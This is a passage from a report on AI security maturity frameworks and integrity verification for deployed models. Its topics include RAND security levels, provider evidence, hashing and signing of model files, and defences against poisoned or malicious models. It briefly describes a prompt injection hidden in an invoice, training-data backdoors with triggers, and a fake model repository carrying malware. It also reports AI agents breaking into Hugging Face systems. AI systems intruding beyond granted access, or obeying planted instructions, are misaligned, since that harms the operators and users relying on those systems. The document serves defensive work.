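The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) changes its requirements as attackers change. Its November 2023 update considered how quickly attackers were exploiting new flaws and told organisations at every level to deal with the most critical ones within 48 hours (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023). Level two is compulsory for most central government bodies, but IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* reports that only 22% of federal entities reached it in 2025. The figure was 25% in 2023 and 15% in 2024. ASD attributes the fall since 2023 to the harder requirements. An organisation could have dropped a level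 without its security getting worse, so a level means little without the date of the version used to assess it.

ASD is preparing a broader successor to the Essential Eight, called the Essentials series. Its consultation on the first part, which covers enterprise IT, ran until 12 July 2026. CyberWyze's *ASD’s Essential Eight Transition Explained* gives the framework's age as one reason for the change. The Essential Eight's measures date from 2017 and don't always fit services where a customer and a cloud provider share responsibility for security. AI deployers have the same difficulty with PaaS and API/SaaS, and the Alliance's deployment tags are an early attempt to address it.

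### RAND's five security levels

RAND took the attacker-based approach further in its 2024 report on protecting AI model weights. A company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and lose control of it in one theft, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the owner's restrictions. RAND wanted a way to describe how hard that theft would be.

The method starts with the possible attacks. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack vectors. They include exploiting unknown software flaws, bribing or threatening staff, and tampering with hardware before it arrives. The researchers then defined five classes of attacker by their people, time, money and existing access, and estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class. A security level is the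 ability to probably stop the corresponding class:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
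| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

For each level, RAND also described a benchmark, an example set of security measures that should be enough to meet it. Each benchmark builds on the one before. Early steps include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can read the weights. At the highest level, the measures also cover buildings, hardware supply and staff vetting, and RAND thought a company would need its government's help to reach that level.

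Several AI companies also define security by attacker in their safety policies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends RAND levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, with higher levels for models that could speed up AI research itself. Anthropic uses its own scale, and when it activated the third level in May 2025, it said the protections covered criminal groups and ordinary insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers. Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for makers of general-purpose models, companies also name the attackers they intend to withstand. These are mostly goals that companies set for themselves, and naming SL3 in a policy doesn't prove that anyone has tested for it.

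Work since then has concentrated on SL5, the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that is developing a standard for SL5 across cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, from March 2026 with an update in June, has 43 controls in ten families and builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls. It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as facilities and hardware, because a company that wants SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would have to start on these now. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who was also lead author of the 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

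RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapts the framework to the know-how behind AI models. It lists 44 attack vectors and defines five cumulative "insight security levels". Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread over code, messages and people's heads, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a look at a screen. RAND calls the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so a company can use it to describe its protection, but it sets no requirements that a company could fail.

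### Good processes against capable attackers

A maturity model that rates processes can give a high rating to a programme that a capable attacker still defeats. Suppose the insurer has a written rule that staff must patch serious flaws in its model-serving software within 30 days. Software enforces the deadline, and a dashboard shows that 98% of patches arrive on time, which qualifies as level 4. An attacker who exploits a flaw on the third day still gets in, even though staff have followed the rule.

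The fault is in the 30-day limit, which the insurer chose without considering how fast attackers move. A level 5 programme should shorten the limit after an incident, but that is too late to prevent the damage from that incident. ASD's 48-hour rule avoids this mistake because the agency based it on how real attackers behave.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* quotes a related complaint from Kirsten Davies, the US defence department's chief information officer: "Compliance doesn't equal security." She objected to checking contractors at one point in time when threats change constantly, and noted that CMMC protects data but does nothing to make a factory's production line more resilient.

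An assessor can verify compliance with a process ladder by checking whether a log or configuration export exists. Process ladders also cover mistakes that involve no attacker, such as an engineer loading the wrong model file. An organisation with records, an agreed standard and regular measurements has a decent chance of noticing when something has gone wrong, including an attack that nobody planned for.

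RAND's levels show who could get in, which is usually what a board or a government wants to know. Under these levels, excellent encryption can't make up for a badly paid administrator who has access to everything, because an attacker needs only one route.

Such a claim is hard to verify. To test SL3, a company could hire ten professionals for several months and give them a budget of $1 million, but if they failed, that would show only that this team had failed with these methods in that time. Nobody can hire the SL5 attacker, whose best techniques are secret. In practice, assessors check whether the benchmark measures are in place, and the SL5 draft, with its 43 controls, is becoming a requirements list like CMMC. That makes it easier to assess, but as with CMMC, a company could meet the requirements and still not stop the attacker.

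A system can also fall below its security level without being changed. In 2024, RAND classified attackers by their people, time and money, and Nevo expects AI to make less-resourced attackers steadily more capable. If $10,000 buys a more effective attack than it did in 2024, a system that was safely at SL2 may no longer be, so an SL rating should include a date.

For most deployers, the bigger limitation is that the levels mainly cover theft. The insurer's claims model uses open weights, which anyone can download. Theft would matter more if the insurer had trained the model further on customers' claims, since the altered weights might reveal some details of those claims. But the more likely attacker is a fraudster who hides an instruction in a repair invoice to make the model recommend payment. SL5 storage would not prevent this, because the fraudster never touches the weights. It also would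 not help if the company that provides the staff assistant replaced the model with a worse version.

Strict access rules make both theft and sabotage of model weights harder, because a thief has to read the weights and a saboteur has to change them. RAND has a separate list of controls for deployed models that includes checking the weights with hashes and digital signatures, but it doesn't assign those controls to levels. The SL5 draft's objectives include the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy.

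A developer guarding secret weights that could help build weapons should base its security levels on the attackers it must resist, because a single failure could be irreversible. An ordinary deployer is better off basing its levels on the maturity of its processes and naming an attacker for each practice meant to resist one. A tester can try to refute a claim of "Level 4 in robustness testing, against a fraudster with several days and $1,000", but "Level 4" alone could mean that the company runs the same easy test every night.

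### Baselines without a ladder

Some documents set requirements or recommendations for AI security without grading how maturely an organisation meets them. They are useful for deciding what a level 3 standard should contain.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft for comment in December 2025, with a fuller draft to follow. Because the profile is voluntary and its wording may change, it is more suitable for planning than for use in contracts.

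The European standards body ETSI has gone further with EN 304 223, a finished European Standard from December 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement, with provisions for parties such as developers and system operators. Companies may adopt it voluntarily, and a customer can write it into a contract. Meeting it doesn't automatically show compliance with the EU AI Act. For that, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing.

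Article 15 of the AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and it mentions attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. "Appropriate" is vague, but harmonised standards should eventually make it more specific. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so a company should check the current text of the Act for its own deadline. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so it would cover a model that set health premiums but probably not the insurer's claims model.

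### What AI ladders have taken and could still take

| Framework | What it rates | What raises the level | Are levels cumulative? | Who assesses | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance AI ladder | AI security programme, by category | Meeting indicators of a more consistent, automated programme | Loosely, with some links between categories | Mostly the organisation | Its own plans |
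| SANS AI ladder | AI security programme, by pillar | Higher scores on a questionnaire | Partly; a weak pillar caps the stage | The organisation | Its own plans |
| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment and SAMM | Responsible AI practices; software security practices | Doing more advanced activities more fully | SAMM's scores add up even with gaps | The organisation or an outsider | Its own plans; sometimes a supplier comparison |
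| Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0 | Cloud security programme, by category | Meeting indicators, many of which software can check | Loosely | The organisation, by survey or software | Its own plans |
| CMMC | Protection of government information | Meeting more requirements | Yes | The contractor for now, with some government checks | Eligibility for contracts |
| C2M2 | Cybersecurity capability, by domain | Adding practices and managing them better | Yes, within each domain | The organisation | Nothing automatic |
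| Essential Eight | Eight technical measures | Meeting requirements aimed at stronger attackers | Yes, across all eight | The organisation or an outsider | Compulsory level for most central government bodies |
| BSIMM | Software security activities | Carrying out rarer activities | No | Black Duck | Comparison with other companies |
| CISA zero trust ladder | Five areas of IT | More automation and coordination | Broadly | The agency | Its own plans |
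| NIST tiers | Management of cyber risk | More rigorous governance | Broadly | The organisation | Its own plans |
| RAND security levels | Protection of model weights | Withstanding a stronger attacker | Yes | No standard assessor | Companies' own safety commitments |

The Alliance took its structure from the cloud ladder and OWASP took its own from SAMM, but the other frameworks have features that would suit AI at least as well.

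C2M2 handles shared responsibility best. When an outside company carries out a practice, the Department of Energy tells organisations to score it on the same scale as their own work, from not implemented to fully implemented, using answers from somebody who knows how the work is done. For its document summariser, the insurer would rate whether anyone checks the model files, inside or outside the company. The person answering needs to know how this is done, because merely assuming that the cloud company does it should earn no credit.

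AI maturity models could easily copy CMMC's expiry dates and deadlines. AI systems change too quickly for a three-year rating to mean much, so a rating could lapse after a year, or earlier if the organisation changed the model. Any gap the assessor allowed could have a fixed deadline for closing it.

The AI maturity models could adopt the Essential Eight's practice of setting numerical requirements based on what attackers do, and publish a dated version whenever the numbers change. They could also adopt its rule that a strong measure can't make up for a weak one. Requiring the same level in all twelve of the Alliance's categories would be excessive, but there is a stronger case for requiring it across the protections on a single deployed model, because careful integrity checks help little if anyone on the internet can reach the endpoint.

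BSIMM's method could help improve the top levels of the AI maturity frameworks, which are tentative. If assessors recorded what a hundred companies did to secure their models, and which of those practices caught real problems, the next versions could draw on stronger evidence than expert opinion.

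## What the deployer and the provider must each show

The insurer can't inspect the model behind its staff assistant, but it depends on someone having done so. An assessor has to identify which company carries out a practice before rating it. OWASP says the organisation that builds and deploys an AI system is by default responsible for dealing with each threat to it, and shares that responsibility if another company hosts part of the system.

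### What the deployer can check

The insurer hosts its claims model itself, so it can inspect nearly everything that happens after the download. It can compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash the maker published. It can change any setting in the serving software, attack the model as often as it likes, and keep every input and output. However, it can't see how the maker trained the model. A matching hash shows the insurer has the file the maker released, but that file could still contain a flaw the maker missed or hid.

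For the document summariser, the insurer can check its own instructions, access rules and logs, and send test attacks to the endpoint. It has to take the cloud company's word for which weights are running, how the servers are set up and which employees can change them. Because another company made the model, the insurer also relies on the cloud company having received the right files.

The staff assistant is harder to check, because the insurer sees only what the model maker's API offers. A hosted model's name refers to a service that may combine the weights with hidden instructions, filters, default settings and serving software. The maker can change any of these without changing the name. The insurer can notice if the assistant's answers get worse, but it may never find out which part changed.

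The table divides the four practices this way. "Provider" means the provider does the work and gives the deployer evidence of it. "Shared" means each company does part of the work, so the assessor needs evidence from both.

| Practice | Self-hosted | PaaS | API/SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity verification | Deployer checks the files | Provider checks the files and supplies evidence | Provider checks the files and supplies evidence |
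| Secure configuration | Deployer sets up the model, servers and network | Shared: deployer controls access, instructions and logging; provider secures the servers | Shared: deployer uses the settings on offer; provider does the rest |
| Robustness testing | Deployer tests the model and the application | Shared: deployer attacks its own application; provider tests the model | Shared: as for PaaS, within the provider's terms of use |
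| Drift monitoring | Deployer watches inputs and behaviour | Shared: deployer watches the answers; provider announces changes | Shared: as for PaaS |

The PaaS and API/SaaS columns differ mainly in how much falls to the deployer. A PaaS deployer can usually decide which networks may reach the endpoint, while a company that buys software with a built-in model may get only an on/off switch. Drift monitoring varies least between types, because anyone who can read a model's answers can watch them for changes.

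### Practices the deployer can't carry out

An assessor can treat a practice that is out of the deployer's hands in three ways:

- Not applicable: the assessor leaves the practice out of the rating.
- Inherited with evidence: the provider carries out the practice, and the deployer gets as much credit as the evidence supports.
- Unmet: the practice matters, but nobody has shown that it happens.

Suppose the insurer rates its self-hosted claims model at level 3 for configuration, robustness testing and drift monitoring, but at level 1 for integrity verification, because nobody has ever compared the files with the maker's hashes. The insurer then moves the same model to an outside host. If the assessor marks integrity verification "not applicable", the model's lowest rating rises from 1 to 3, even though somebody could still load the wrong file and the insurer can no longer check for itself.

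The move might have made the model safer, since a good host may check its files far more carefully than the insurer did. Treating the practice as inherited allows for this by letting the insurer earn a higher rating if the host shows that its software checks the hash every time a server loads the model. The insurer still has to ask for the evidence, read it and ask again when it goes out of date. If it does this only when somebody remembers, it should get level 2 at most, however good the host's checks are. If the host shows nothing, the practice is unmet and the rating stays at 1.

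"Not applicable" is sometimes the correct rating, and MTSI's *AAIRAF Assessor Checklist v5.3* (2025) allows it with a justification. A good justification shows that the risk is absent, not just that the deployer can't do anything about it. For example, a deployer that hosts its own model doesn't need advance notice of the provider's changes, because no provider can change that model. Similarly, before using the Alliance's deployment tags to filter out an objective meant for self-hosting, a company should ask whether the risk is gone or has only moved to the provider.

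The rating describes how well the model is protected, whoever is responsible for protecting it. A small company could object that "unmet" punishes it for a large provider's silence, but the insurer's customers face the same risk whoever is at fault. The insurer can still decide to accept the gap. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to look for a formal record of that decision when a company puts off fixing a problem.

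### OWASP's requirements for hosted models

In OWASP's verification standard, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* sets out four requirements for models that a provider runs. Their wording and numbering can differ between versions, so a contract should quote them from the released version 1.0.

| Requirement | Assurance level | What the deployer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| C3.5.1 | 1 | List every hosted model with its provider, endpoint, identifier, version if available, and any fallback or routing to other models |
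| C3.5.2 | 2 | Re-evaluate security after the provider changes the model, version or routing, before continuing to use it for high-risk work |
| C3.5.3 | 2 | Log the exact model identifier that the provider returns, or record that it didn't supply one |
| C3.5.4 | 3 | Stop the system or require explicit approval if the provider discloses too little about the model's identity or changes to it |

Models used only for fallback or routing are easy to miss in the inventory. When the summariser's usual model is busy, the service might send a medical report to a different one. An inventory that lists only the usual model would then omit a model that wrote some of the summaries.

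It is difficult for a deployer to re-evaluate a changed model before continuing to use it unless the provider gives advance notice. If the provider switches models overnight, the insurer's adjusters will be reading the new model's summaries before anyone has tested it. To avoid this, the insurer would have to stop using the summariser until the tests were finished, or stay on the old version if the provider still offered it.

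Under the logging requirement, the deployer must record a missing identifier explicitly, because a blank field could also mean that the logging had failed. A good log would let the insurer find every claim that a faulty version had handled. However, the identifier is only the provider's statement about what it ran. If the provider changes a filter and keeps the same identifier, the log will show nothing unusual. *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, treats this kind of change as a separate threat. Its related controls include keeping the model version fixed and retesting after any material change.

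Under C3.5.4, when the provider discloses too little, a high-assurance system must either "fail closed", meaning stop working, or have explicit approval to continue. The requirement does not define "sufficient" disclosure, and approval could easily become a formality. Each approval should record the missing information, the person accepting the risk and an expiry date. OWASP lists regulated industries as an example for assurance level 3, so the insurer could reasonably apply this requirement to the summariser even if it tests everything else at level 2.

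Level 1, the lowest assurance level, is much stricter for self-hosted models than for hosted ones. The deployer of a self-hosted model must check the signature and hash of every model file before deployment and again on loading, and must reject any file that doesn't match. For a hosted model, level 1 requires only an entry in the inventory, so moving a model to a host makes the level easier to pass. This difference is reasonable because a tester can't check files that the deployer doesn't have. But an assessor who uses the standard to rate integrity verification should also ask for the provider's evidence, even at level 1.

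### Roles in the AI Controls Matrix

The Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* classifies each control partly by who owns it. Its five roles divide the work as follows:

- A model provider trains and distributes models. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) include fine-tuned models, which somebody has trained further on extra examples.
- An orchestrated service provider runs models for others. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* cover deployment infrastructure, scaling and connections to APIs.
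- An application provider builds something on top of a model for people to use, as *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) define the role.
- A cloud service provider supplies the underlying infrastructure, which is the subject of *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026).
- An AI customer uses the resulting services, platforms or applications.

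One company can have several roles. For the document summariser, the model's maker is the model provider, and the cloud company is both the orchestrated service provider and the cloud service provider. The insurer is an AI customer, but it also wrote the instructions and built the tool its adjusters use, so it is arguably an application provider too.

That second role greatly affects what the insurer must do. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* mark ten of the 13 Model Security controls "Not Applicable" to customers. The ten include analysing attacks on the model, verifying signatures and continuously monitoring performance. Other roles are still responsible for these controls, and the guidance on shared responsibilities names application providers for seven of them. If the insurer called itself only a customer, it could drop seven controls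 that it may need to address as the company that built the summariser.

The other three controls do apply to customers. For integrity checks, the customer should require "verifiable evidence" from the application provider when vetting vendors, which amounts to inheriting the practice with evidence. The customer should also agree on targets for the model's performance and reliability, and decide how much risk it will accept from open-weight models.

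Even a company that is only a customer must test its AI applications. Under application security, the Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to confirm that customers regularly attack their own AI applications and use the findings to improve their input and output controls. Marking the control on attack analysis "not applicable" therefore doesn't excuse the insurer from robustness testing.

### What a provider's evidence can prove

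The Alliance's AI-CAIQ questionnaire records which controls a provider claims to have. It helps customers find gaps, because a vague or missing answer shows them where to ask more. A "yes" proves much less, because it can cover very different practices. The matrix requires integrity checks at least once a year, depending on risk, and after the model changes hands, so a provider that checks every server each morning and one that checks a single stored copy once a year could both answer "yes". The insurer should ask which copies the provider checks, how often, and when a check last failed.

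An audit report shows that someone outside the provider has examined evidence about its controls, but its usefulness depends on its scope. A SOC 2 report, a common type of audit report on a service company's controls, might cover logins and backups thoroughly but omit model weights. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to confirm that routine security tests and audits explicitly include AI features. The customer should check the report for the same thing, along with its dates and the names of the services covered. The Alliance also warns customers not to rely solely on their providers' audits. For example, an audit of the cloud company won't show that the insurer gave all its staff access to the summariser.

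A contract proves only that the provider made a promise, though it may give the customer a remedy if the provider breaks it. FINOS recommends contract terms on data handling, retention and deletion, intellectual property, liability and supply-chain integrity. The clauses most useful to an assessor produce evidence, such as 30 days' notice of a model change or a copy of the latest robustness tests. An assessor cannot check a promise of "industry-standard security". The customer also has to tell the provider what it needs. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' information security, includes this in its AI requirements, as well as a review of each model's "model card", the maker's description of the model and its limits.

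A provider can also sign a statement cryptographically. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement could still be false. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, leaves each customer to decide which signers to trust, and to trust a signer less if it turns out to have made a false claim. A signed record of the weights on each server would be better evidence than a questionnaire, because the provider couldn't change it later without being detected.

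All of this evidence comes from the provider or from an auditor, usually one the provider hires. The insurer's own tests are a valuable independent check, although they can't reveal what is happening inside the service. If the provider reports no changes in March but the summariser starts leaving out old injuries that month, the insurer has a specific reason to ask for more evidence.

### Four cases that don't fit neatly

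Three deployment types can't cover every arrangement. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has a more detailed list. It separates on-premises from cloud deployment, and distinguishes model, inference (running the model) and software services from models integrated into products. When a case is unclear, the assessor should find out who holds the files, who can change them and who can see the settings, then assign each practice separately.

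**Open weights on rented machines.** The claims model is still self-hosted if the insurer runs it on rented bare servers, so a certificate from the cloud company doesn't count as integrity verification of the model. The insurer does inherit the cloud company's security for the building, the hardware and the software that separates customers. An audit report is suitable evidence for these, because cloud audits have long covered such controls.

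**A third party hosting an open-weight model.** Many companies run popular open-weight models and sell access to them. Although the weights are public, the deployer can't see which files the host has loaded, so the host must supply the integrity evidence, much as in PaaS. The model's maker may have no contract with the host or the deployer, and no reason to answer a questionnaire.

Hosts also sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed files won't match the maker's published hashes, and the maker's safety tests may no longer reflect how the model behaves. At assurance level 2, OWASP requires repeating the same safety tests on the compressed model and linking the results to that exact version. The deployer should ask the host for those results. Unlike customers of a closed model, it can also download the original weights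 and compare the two models' answers.

**The deployer's fine-tuned model on a cloud platform.** If the insurer fine-tunes the summariser on 5,000 of its old medical reports, it helps to make a new model and takes on part of the model provider's role. Only the insurer can show where the reports came from, who approved them and whether anybody tampered with them. At assurance level 3, OWASP also requires somebody other than the person who requested the training to authorise it.

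If the cloud platform trains the model and never releases the new weights, the insurer can verify the training data it sent and keep the record of the training job, but the platform has to show that it is serving the resulting model unaltered. If the insurer trains the model elsewhere and uploads it, the insurer can hash the files first and ask the platform to confirm the same hashes. Either way, the insurer has to do more of the robustness testing than it did before, because the original maker tested a different model and fine-tuning can weaken resistance to attack even when the training data looks harmless.

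Suppose the vendor of the insurer's email software adds a feature that summarises customer complaints by calling a model maker's API, which runs on a cloud company's servers. The insurer has a contract only with the vendor, and neither company can inspect the model's weights. If the vendor answers "our AI partner handles integrity", it is passing on another company's claim. The insurer should ask for the evidence the vendor received, the names of the model and any fallback models, and notice of changes.

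The vendor may refuse, especially if the insurer is a small customer. The insurer can still limit who uses the feature and test it on made-up complaints before switching it on. Those steps count towards its own share of configuration and robustness testing. The requirement for integrity verification is still unmet, so the insurer has to decide whether to accept that for customer complaints or leave the feature off.

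## Integrity verification at each level

Checking the files of a self-hosted model shows with near certainty whether they are the approved ones, while tests of a hosted model's answers sometimes give the wrong result. Neither method can show whether the approved model was safe.

### Registering, hashing and signing

Verifying the insurer's self-hosted claims model starts with a register entry, which gives checks a record to compare the files against. The entry should list the model's name and version, every file in the package, the source of the files and the person who approved them. OWASP's *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* requires a register and a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of components, at assurance level 1.

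Besides the weights, the same chapter covers the package's configuration files, tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model processes), adapters (small sets of extra weights from fine-tuning) and any separate safety model. An attacker who can't change the weights could do similar damage by replacing the safety model with one that approves everything.

The insurer then records the cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of every file. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a recorded hash.

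The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends putting all the hashes in one list, called a manifest. For all but small models, it advises hashing each file separately, so that a computer can hash several files at once. This also lets a deployer check only the files it will use, which helps when a download contains the same weights in several formats.

Hashing takes time because the computer has to read every byte. A model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. If the server hashes 2 GB a second, the check adds 70 seconds to each load. That hardly matters for a claims server that restarts once a week, but a team whose service starts extra servers whenever demand rises may be tempted to turn the check off.

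Hashing four files at once would cut the delay to about 18 seconds, if the storage can deliver 8 GB a second. The software could also hash the data while loading it into memory, as long as the model serves no requests until the hashes match. This avoids reading the files twice and prevents an attacker from swapping them between the check and the load.

Hashes alone don't stop an attacker who can change the manifest that lists them. Suppose someone gets write access to the folder that holds both the claims model and its manifest. They replace the weights with a version that recommends paying every invoice from one garage. The hash function is public, so they compute the new hashes and overwrite the old ones. When the server next starts, the hashes match, so it loads the attacker's model.

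A digital signature on the manifest prevents this. The signer has a private key, which creates signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. The insurer's security team signs the manifest and keeps the private key on a separate system. The attacker can still rewrite the weights and the manifest, but can't produce the team's signature for the new manifest, so the server refuses to load the model.

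This works only if the server confirms that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, because otherwise the attacker could sign with their own key. That list must be somewhere the attacker can't edit. The server must also confirm that the register still approves this version, since an old model with a known weakness still has a genuine signature.

A company without signing tools could stop the same attacker by keeping the hash list in a separate register that the model server can read but not change. Signatures are more useful when files pass between several parties, because each recipient can check the files without trusting everyone who stored them. However, signing requires a private key that must be kept secret. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces the risk of a stolen key by using certificates that expire quickly.

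### Checking at deployment and at load

Like OWASP, CoSAI recommends checking model files more than once, immediately after download and again just before the software loads them into memory. A check at download can't detect changes made later, while the files are in storage. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) warns that misconfigured storage permissions could let an insider change the weights and compromise every application that uses them.

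Checking a model only at load also leaves a gap, because the copy in memory can change afterward. If the claims server started in March and is still running in June, hashing the files on disk does not verify that copy. Scheduled restarts force a new check.

The insurer also needs a plan for a failed check, because an engineer with no good copy to restore will be under pressure to load the rejected one. RAND's controls for deployed models include regular backups of the weights in a secure location. At assurance level 2, OWASP's chapter requires that a rollback restore the weights, configuration and dependencies together, because old weights with a new tokenizer may produce nonsense.

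Provenance records cover the model's history before it reached the server. At assurance level 3, OWASP requires them to include who authorised the model, checksums of its training data, test results, the signing certificate, a timestamp and the environments where it may run. OWASP also requires a map of every service that depends on each model. If the maker of the claims model announced a flaw, the insurer could use that map to find any other tool built on the same weights.

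For an open-weight model, the insurer can fill in only part of the record. It knows where and when it downloaded the files, who approved them and how they performed in its own tests. If the maker doesn't publish checksums of the training data, the insurer should mark that field as unknown. An insurer that fine-tunes the model in several stages has more to record, because OWASP's level 3 requires a check on each stage's output before the next stage uses it.

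### Hardware attestation

An attestation is a statement about a model or system, signed by a person or company. The Coalition for Secure AI describes attestations about a model's integrity ("these files have these hashes"), its provenance ("this process produced it from these inputs") and other properties, such as its score on a particular test.

With hardware attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software it is running. This requires a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to read or alter. When the serving software starts there, the hardware computes its hash and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Before sending any data, another computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. If the approved software itself verifies the model's files, the attestation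 also indirectly covers the weights.

Hardware attestation protects against an intruder or administrator who controls the whole server and could switch off an ordinary check. An insurer probably doesn't need it for a claims model that runs on its own servers and only makes recommendations. The case is stronger for a model that approves large payments alone, or one that handles medical records on another company's machines. In either case, the insurer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to work out the correct hash.

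### Who signs models now

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation. An OMS signature covers the manifest and is stored in a separate file, so it works with any model format. OMS supports both traditional certificates and Sigstore's short-lived ones. According to CoSAI, some general-purpose signing tools don't scale well to very large models.

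NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog this way since March 2025, and CoSAI calls NGC the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA also helped define the format, and one of its staff co-edited CoSAI's paper, so its adoption is better evidence that signing can work at scale than of wide demand. Deployers should expect to find models that their makers have not signed.

The insurer can sign such a model itself. It compares the download with any hashes the maker has published, runs its own tests and then signs the manifest. OWASP allows this because it requires a signature from "authorized entities", not specifically from the maker. The insurer's signature shows that nobody has changed the files since the insurer approved them, but not whether anyone tampered with them earlier.

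CoSAI defines three maturity levels for signing models. The lowest covers a model's integrity and its maker's identity. The next links signatures into a chain, so that a fine-tuned model points back to the original. The highest has software read detailed attestations and apply the company's rules to them, for example by rejecting models trained on data the company doesn't trust. These levels rate what the signatures contain, not whether companies check them. A company that enforces basic signatures on every model it runs deserves a higher maturity level than one that has detailed signatures but doesn't check them.

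### Poisoned models and malicious files

A signature can't reveal anything that went wrong before the model was signed. An attacker can poison a model by planting examples in its training data, which may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. A poisoned claims model might work normally until an invoice contains a certain phrase, then recommend payment. If the maker signs that model without knowing about the backdoor, its hashes will match and its signature will be valid every time the insurer loads it.

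According to CoSAI, attackers can put text on web pages that a model maker will later collect for training, fine-tune an existing model on poisoned data and pass it on, or edit the weights directly. CoSAI also warns that some backdoors can escape standard quality tests.

Changing a model's behaviour doesn't take much data. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on 500 examples each, using a single graphics processor. In some runs the examples were harmful questions and answers. Their test detected a change within the first pass through the data, but it relied on comparing each altered model with a clean original. If the original is itself poisoned, a deployer has no clean copy for comparison. The lack of a clean copy also makes it hard to know how many poisoned models are in circulation, because a good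 backdoor looks like normal behaviour until someone uses the trigger.

In May 2026, someone copied the description of an OpenAI privacy filter word for word into a fake repository on Hugging Face, a public hub with more than a million models. Hive Security reports that the fake became the hub's top trending model within 18 hours, with over 244,000 downloads. It included a script that installed password-stealing software on any Windows computer that ran it. Many people who downloaded the package may never have run the script, and the number of infected machines is unknown. The security company HiddenLayer later found other repositories with the same malicious loader, according to Claw Times.

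A hash list from the fake repository would have been useless, because the attacker would have written it. A signature would have helped only if OpenAI had signed the real model and users had refused files without it. The simplest defence was the register entry. Anyone who had to record the exact source of the files and get a colleague to approve it had a chance to notice that the repository didn't belong to OpenAI.

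The danger in that case came from a script, but a weights file can also carry code. Opening a file in pickle, a common Python format for saving data, can run commands. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the numbers without executable code. A signature doesn't protect against this either, since a signed pickle file can still be malicious. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule a company might add to its deployment policy. The insurer should adopt that rule and also reject any file that isn't in the manifest. Somebody should read any script that came with a model before the insurer runs it.

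### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, attackers used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines, then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that left more than 17,000 recorded events. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

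Anyone who had downloaded a model needed to know whether the intruders had changed it. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are small applications on the site). It also said its published software packages and container images were clean. It was still working out whether the attack had affected any customer or partner data.

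That is reassuring but doesn't prove that nothing changed. Dubach (2026) summarises a later account from Hugging Face, which found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, a database and some source-code repositories, but that no unauthorised software change had shipped. Dubach points out that the agents may still have had the access to make one.

A deployer with its own records didn't have to depend on the company's investigation. The agents were active from 9 to 13 July, so if the insurer had hashed its claims model in May, it could download the same version again and compare the hashes. A valid signature from the model's maker would have been just as good, because an intruder at the hub doesn't have the maker's private key. But a deployer that first recorded its hashes on 14 July would have been trusting whatever the hub was serving that day.

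### Testing which model a provider runs

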